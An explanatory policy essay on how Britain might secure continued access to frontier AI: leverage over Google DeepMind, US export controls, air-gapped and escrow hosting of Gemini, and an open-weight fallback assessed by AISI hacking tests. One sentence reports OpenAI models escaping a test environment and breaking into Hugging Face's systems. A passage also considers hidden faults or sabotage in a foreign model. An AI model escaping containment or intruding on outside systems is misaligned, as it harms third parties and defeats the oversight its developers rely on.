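Central government has more freedom when it offers something extra. Large data centres may wait years for a grid connection, and ministers have created "AI growth zones" with quicker planning and better access to power. They could openly offer such help to companies that agree to firm terms for testing. Google would value this, but it can also build in countries with cheaper electricity. Britain wants the data centres for its own reasons, and if it threatened to withhold power, it might get neither the data centres nor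 access to frontier AI.

Visas matter more to a research lab than to most employers because many of its staff come from abroad. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for its main skilled-worker visa, which made London a more attractive place to put foreign researchers. Quick, cheap British visas help keep the lab in the country. If Britain restricted visas to punish the lab, it would drive out the people it hopes to benefit from.

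Public purchasing is a stronger tool with small companies than with Google, because a start-up may depend on one large government order, while Google would welcome the business but does not need it. In June 2026 the government planned to buy AI chips from British firms to stop them leaving, after the chip designers Graphcore and Alphawave were sold to foreign buyers (The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*). The 2025 memorandum also rules out favouring Google in procurement because of that agreement.

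Britain may get further by offering companies things that are hard to find elsewhere. The Bennett School post on AI sovereignty argues that a state which controls its own data infrastructure can choose how foreign companies build on it. Health records are the obvious example, though patients might object to their use in bargaining. Britain can also offer AISI's skill in finding weaknesses, which companies want and the institute can provide without threatening anyone. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy".

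Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, doubts that Britain has much influence. City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* reports his view that the country relies on American technology to an "astonishing" degree. He would rather it ran open-weight models, even Chinese ones, on its own machines. His doubt seems right about Gemini's weights, which Britain is unlikely to obtain whatever it offers. But he is too pessimistic about testing, where Google gives up much less and the government got AISI's early access restored in October.

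### Relocation and retaliation

Google's best response to British pressure is to move work elsewhere. Paul Nightingale and James Phillips found that a single institution such as DeepMind could match or exceed the performance of Britain's universities as a whole in top AI research, according to Verdict's *UK's over-dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness*. When so much of a country's AI research strength is in one company, its government has to take even a vague threat to leave seriously.

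The drug industry shows how such a threat works. In September 2025 the American company Merck abandoned a £1 billion research centre that it was building at King's Cross, complaining that British governments undervalued new medicines. Three months later, under pressure from Washington as well, the government agreed that the health service would pay more for them. The state gave way even though it had far more power over Merck than it has over Google, because the health service is almost the only large buyer of medicines in Britain.

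Moving Google DeepMind would be expensive for Google too. Many researchers have families in London and would take a job with a competitor rather than move to California. Google has also just opened a very large building there. But Google can make Britain less important without moving any staff, by giving the next big project to a team in Mountain View. Officials in London might not notice for a year.

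Washington could make a dispute much more damaging for Britain. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with new tariffs and limits on American chip exports. That December, days after Britain signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the United States suspended work on the technology agreement that the memorandum promises to support, reportedly because it wanted trade concessions. Britain's public AI computers run on American chips, so a dispute over one model could also affect the computers Britain would use to run a replacement.

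## Contracts and domestic hosting that could secure use

Britain could avoid many of these disputes by settling the terms of use while relations are good. Google already sells Gemini in several forms, some much harder to withdraw than others. The table compares them with three alternatives: leaving the weights with a third party, getting a promise from the US government, and running a model that anyone can download.

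| Arrangement | Who controls the weights | Who supplies new versions | If Washington orders Google to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service with UK processing | Google | Google, automatically | The service ends |
| Gemini on the customer's own connected server | Google, through a constant online check | Google | The model shuts down within about half an hour |
| Air-gapped hosting (no link to outside networks) | The customer has the machine but can't extract the weights | Google, by physical delivery or a brief private link | The installed version can keep running, but updates and support stop |
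| Weights in escrow | A third party | Google, by depositing each version | The third party releases the last deposit, if it dares |
| Guarantee between governments | Google | Google | Washington keeps its promise or breaks it |
| Open-weight model on public machines | The state | The model's developer, while it keeps publishing | Nothing changes |

### Keeping the data in Britain

An ordinary cloud contract with British processing is the easiest to buy, but the customer has to set it up carefully. Programs send their requests to an address called an endpoint. Google Cloud warns that customers who choose its global endpoint can't control or know which region handles a request. Even with a British endpoint, Google guarantees local processing only for the features listed in its *Supported capabilities*, which has separate lists for individual countries and for larger regions such as the EU.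 A hospital would have to check each feature before using it on patient records.

Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that keeping data in a country doesn't end the country's dependence on a foreign cloud and a foreign model. If Google had to withdraw Gemini, a hospital that relied on it would still have its records in Britain but would have no model to read them.

### A server that needs permission to run

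Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Google's software in their own buildings. According to Google Cloud's technical documentation, a customer using the connected version of Gemini buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the model. The weights are stored in a protected part of the machine that the customer can't read.

The server must continually prove to Google, over the internet, that it is running approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection is restored. The check also relies on a service from Intel, another American company. A British department could therefore lose access to the model even if it owned the server, the building and the electricity supply. The documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

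### Air-gapped hosting and the Ministry of Defence

The air-gapped version needs no connection to Google, and Google Cloud's product sheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* says it is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Staff download the software on another computer, carry it in on a portable drive and check that the files are intact, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Customers can manage the encryption keys for their own stored data, but this doesn't give them the keys to Google's weights.

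Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were available on Google Distributed Cloud by August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Pro the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer this for their latest models. By April 2026, Google was offering its latest Flash models to air-gapped customers (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

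In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google a £400 million contract for an air-gapped cloud. Google Cloud (2025) promised that the ministry would directly control its critical data, that the data would stay in Britain, and that a dedicated British team would manage the technology. It also promised "advanced AI and machine learning tools" but didn't name Gemini.

The ministry could probably add Gemini easily, since the platform supports it. But according to Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the company offers its models on the air-gapped platform at different prices, so a platform purchase may not include them. The undated product sheet lists translation, text recognition and speech transcription but not Gemini. The public record doesn't show whether the ministry has it.

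If it does, and Washington orders Google to stop supplying Gemini abroad, Google could not remotely switch off the ministry's copy. But the announcement doesn't cover the details that would determine how long the ministry could keep it running. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a smaller product from Cirrascale, an American cloud company, which keeps the weights only in temporary memory, so the model is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to one of the companies. To get a new version, the customer connects briefly to Google over a private line or receives a replacement server.

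The ministry's racks may work differently. If they don't, a power cut during a dispute could end the ministry's access, so the contract needs to let British staff restart the model without Google's help. The ministry would also need spare parts, and people who could maintain the system if Google withdrew its team.

Sharing the copy would be harder. Woodward and Rogoyski say the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required licences for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports from the United States. Under a similar letter about Gemini, the ministry might be able to keep using its own copy but need American permission to give one to the health service. It would be reluctant to ignore that rule because one purpose of the Google contract, SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google* reports, is to share information securely with the United States.

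Air-gapped hosting is still the strongest form of access to Gemini that Google openly sells, and customers can buy it in countries that don't host Google DeepMind's headquarters. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a multi-year agreement for Google's air-gapped cloud three months after Britain did. Early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

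### Leaving the weights with a third party

Businesses that depend on one supplier's software sometimes use escrow. The supplier deposits the source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. The same method could work for a frontier lab's model weights, though no lab appears to have publicly agreed to it.

Google would deposit an encrypted copy of Gemini with a British escrow company, along with the software and instructions for running it. A separate body would hold the decryption key, so neither could use the model alone. Google would deposit each new version within, say, a month of its launch, and the escrow company would test it to check that nothing is missing. The contract would name the events that trigger release of the copy, such as Google withdrawing Gemini from British public services for more than a week.

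Google sells versions of Gemini that run on Nvidia chips on customers' premises. If it deposited one of these, Britain wouldn't have to convert a model built for Google's own chips, which Google uses to train Gemini and which British public computers mostly lack.

The bigger obstacle is legal. Escrow is attractive mainly because Google wouldn't have to do anything when the dispute began, but the US government could tell the escrow company that it needed an American licence to release the copy. A company with American customers might well obey. A public body would be harder to intimidate, though Google might trust it less.

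The US government could also block the deposits in advance. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with easier terms for eighteen close allies, including Britain. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Google may therefore be able to make a deposit now that a later rule would forbid.

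Google has good reasons to refuse to deposit a copy of its best model's weights. A second copy would increase the risk of theft, and whoever received it could train away the model's safeguards. Other governments would want the same terms. Google might be more willing to deposit a Flash model, or a version six months behind its best. That would protect Britain less, but it would be far better than nothing in the first months of a dispute.

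### Promises from Washington

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for continued access as they do for energy and defence supplies. Under an agreement, the producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before restricting one, exempt some of their users and offer a remedy if it broke the terms. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, some countries are already seeking legal arrangements for assured access to foreign models.

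Such terms might be included in deals made under the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell packages of AI technology abroad. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that the Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that buyers use their wider strengths to get enforceable guarantees written into packages like these.

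The government making the promise is also the one most likely to break it, and no British court could make it comply. Even so, a modest promise of thirty days' notice could be useful because it would let a hospital move to another model in an orderly way, whereas in June some businesses stopped in the middle of a task. Britain could also ask Washington to approve an escrow release in advance. A later administration could cancel the approval, but it couldn't retrieve a file that Britain had already decrypted.

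### What priority access has produced

Google DeepMind promised Britain priority access in its 2025 memorandum, but there is little public evidence of what this has delivered. Neither side appears to have published how many British scientists have received tools earlier than others or been allowed to use them more.

The best-known British examples are older than the memorandum. In early 2025 José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tried Google's AI co-scientist on a question about how genes spread between bacteria. Within two days it suggested the explanation they had spent years working out and had not yet published. But researchers at Stanford and at Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, also had early access to the tool. In June 2025 the government announced Extract, a program based on Gemini that turns old planning documents into usable data for councils, but any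 government could have built it as a paying customer.

VentureBeat reports that Google's public-sector research programme also gives American universities and research institutions access to AlphaFold, the AI co-scientist and a version of Gemini for education. British scientists may get quicker approval or larger allowances than others, and meeting the developers in London may help them use the tools well. But none of the arrangements made public so far seems to have required the lab to be in Britain.

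### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates has tried to secure access by hosting American machines, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Few countries can spend as much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a small, capital-rich monarchy with a centralised government and a sovereign wealth fund. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024.

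In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had agreed to give up Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is taking a similar approach, with over $100 billion in planned investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

The United Arab Emirates got chips it might otherwise have struggled to buy, but it doesn't fully control all of them. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and Oracle, an American company, operates it. Britain's Isambard-AI has a similar number of older chips, but a British university runs it for the government. Britain would probably find it easier than Abu Dhabi would to keep its machine working in a dispute with Washington.

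Neither kind of hosting preserved access in June 2026, when users in Abu Dhabi and London lost Claude Fable 5. The Emirates' deal was mainly about chips, and a country can have many American chips without the right to run any particular American model on them.

### How common foreign partners are

Most countries with national AI projects have made some version of this compromise. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index tracks government-backed efforts to build computing capacity, models or datasets outside the United States and China. The first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors. About 70 per cent of the projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American partner.

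CNAS's August update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184 projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31 to 37 per cent, and these made up about half of the projects added since January. This could be a real move towards independence, or some governments may have become less willing to name their suppliers. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that governments that build their own data centres to escape American cloud companies only shift their dependence to another layer of American technology.

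That is true, but the risks differ by layer. A cloud company can close an account in seconds, whereas the chips already in Bristol would keep working if their maker stopped selling to Britain. The index records whether an American company takes part in a project, but that is a poor guide to how quickly the company could stop it.

More countries are also training models from scratch, partly because they fear being cut off. Such efforts now make up about 40 per cent of the model projects, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). These models are all far behind the frontier, though some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus model to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version beat one of Meta's models at that task. CNAS lists Britain among the few places with working programmes in computing,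 models and data. A group of British firms has been building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026.

### Guarantees, domestic machines and a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski combine several arrangements because they don't think any one is safe enough. A government would negotiate guarantees for the best foreign models and use them while they were available. Important organisations would have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model in reserve. The state would store the reserve model's weights and have enough machines in the country to run it.

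They also want organisations to regularly practise switching models. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a program built around one may fail with another. A department that had never practised could have a good model on its disks and still need weeks to get it working.

The United States is taking similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

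Besides the machines for domestic inference, Woodward and Rogoyski expect a country to spend less than $10 million on adapting a national model, and tens of millions a year on testing and training staff. Britain can afford all of this, and they conclude that its remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. The machines do need enough chips. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 to run Kimi K3, well above the minimum needed to hold the weights. Isambard-AI has room for about 85 installations of that size.

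Chatham House notes that the British government's AI plan covers three kinds of computing: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but in Britain, and abroad through partners. A fallback in case of a dispute with Washington should run on publicly owned or allocated computing, or at least on machines that no American company operates.

### How good the fallback would be

The hacking tests that AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026 give some idea of how good a fallback it would be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the full results. One test was the attack on a simulated company network. The other, ExploitBench, used the flaws in Chrome and gave a model credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program, as well as for a full takeover.

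| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | None reported | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

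The 76 per cent average comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 achieved no full takeovers.

A country that had to rely on Kimi K3 as a fallback would therefore have lost a great deal of hacking ability, but Kimi K3 would still have been much better than any model it could have downloaded a month earlier. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI had found that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models shrank during 2026.

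The tests have limits. The developer had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model meant the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The closed models ran with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, which is dangerous in general but helps a defender who wants to attack a copy of a hospital network to find its weak points.

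The assessment also measured attack, but most officials would use a fallback to write, summarise and program, and the gap may be smaller for those tasks. There is one encouraging example of open-weight models being used for defence. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

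### Chinese weights, American chips

Relying on Kimi K3 could mean swapping dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, because China could stop its companies from publishing their next models. But TechInformed reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, and Beijing can't withdraw any copy already stored in Britain. If China blocked future releases, Britain would lose updates, which would be slower to take effect and easier to manage than having a service switched off.

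A Chinese model might also have hidden faults, deliberate or accidental. Running it offline would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but not from writing subtly unsafe code that British programmers then used elsewhere. AISI could look for such behaviour, and a second model could check the code, but neither would catch everything. For the most sensitive work, Britain might reasonably choose a weaker model from a country it trusts more.

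The US government might interfere with this option as well. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged it not to treat a model that someone runs on their own machines like a service operated from China. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other side. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that a government should lawfully download and keep the weights it may need, because a download site can close too.

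The machines would still use American chips. An export ban wouldn't stop the installed ones, but it would cut off replacements, and perhaps repairs and software updates. Britain could probably manage for a year or two by giving urgent work priority. After that, the fallback would become steadily less useful as chips failed and models grew larger. Buying spares early would help. Using chips from more than one company would also help, but today nearly all realistic alternatives to Nvidia are American as well.

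Another objection is that June was a one-off, and that export controls on software fail anyway, as American limits on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it, and that controls which eventually fail can still do harm for months or years. They admit to generalising from a single case. But the fallback would be worth having even if the events of June were never repeated, because the stored weights and public machines would also help if a supplier went bankrupt, raised its prices sharply or had a long technical failure.
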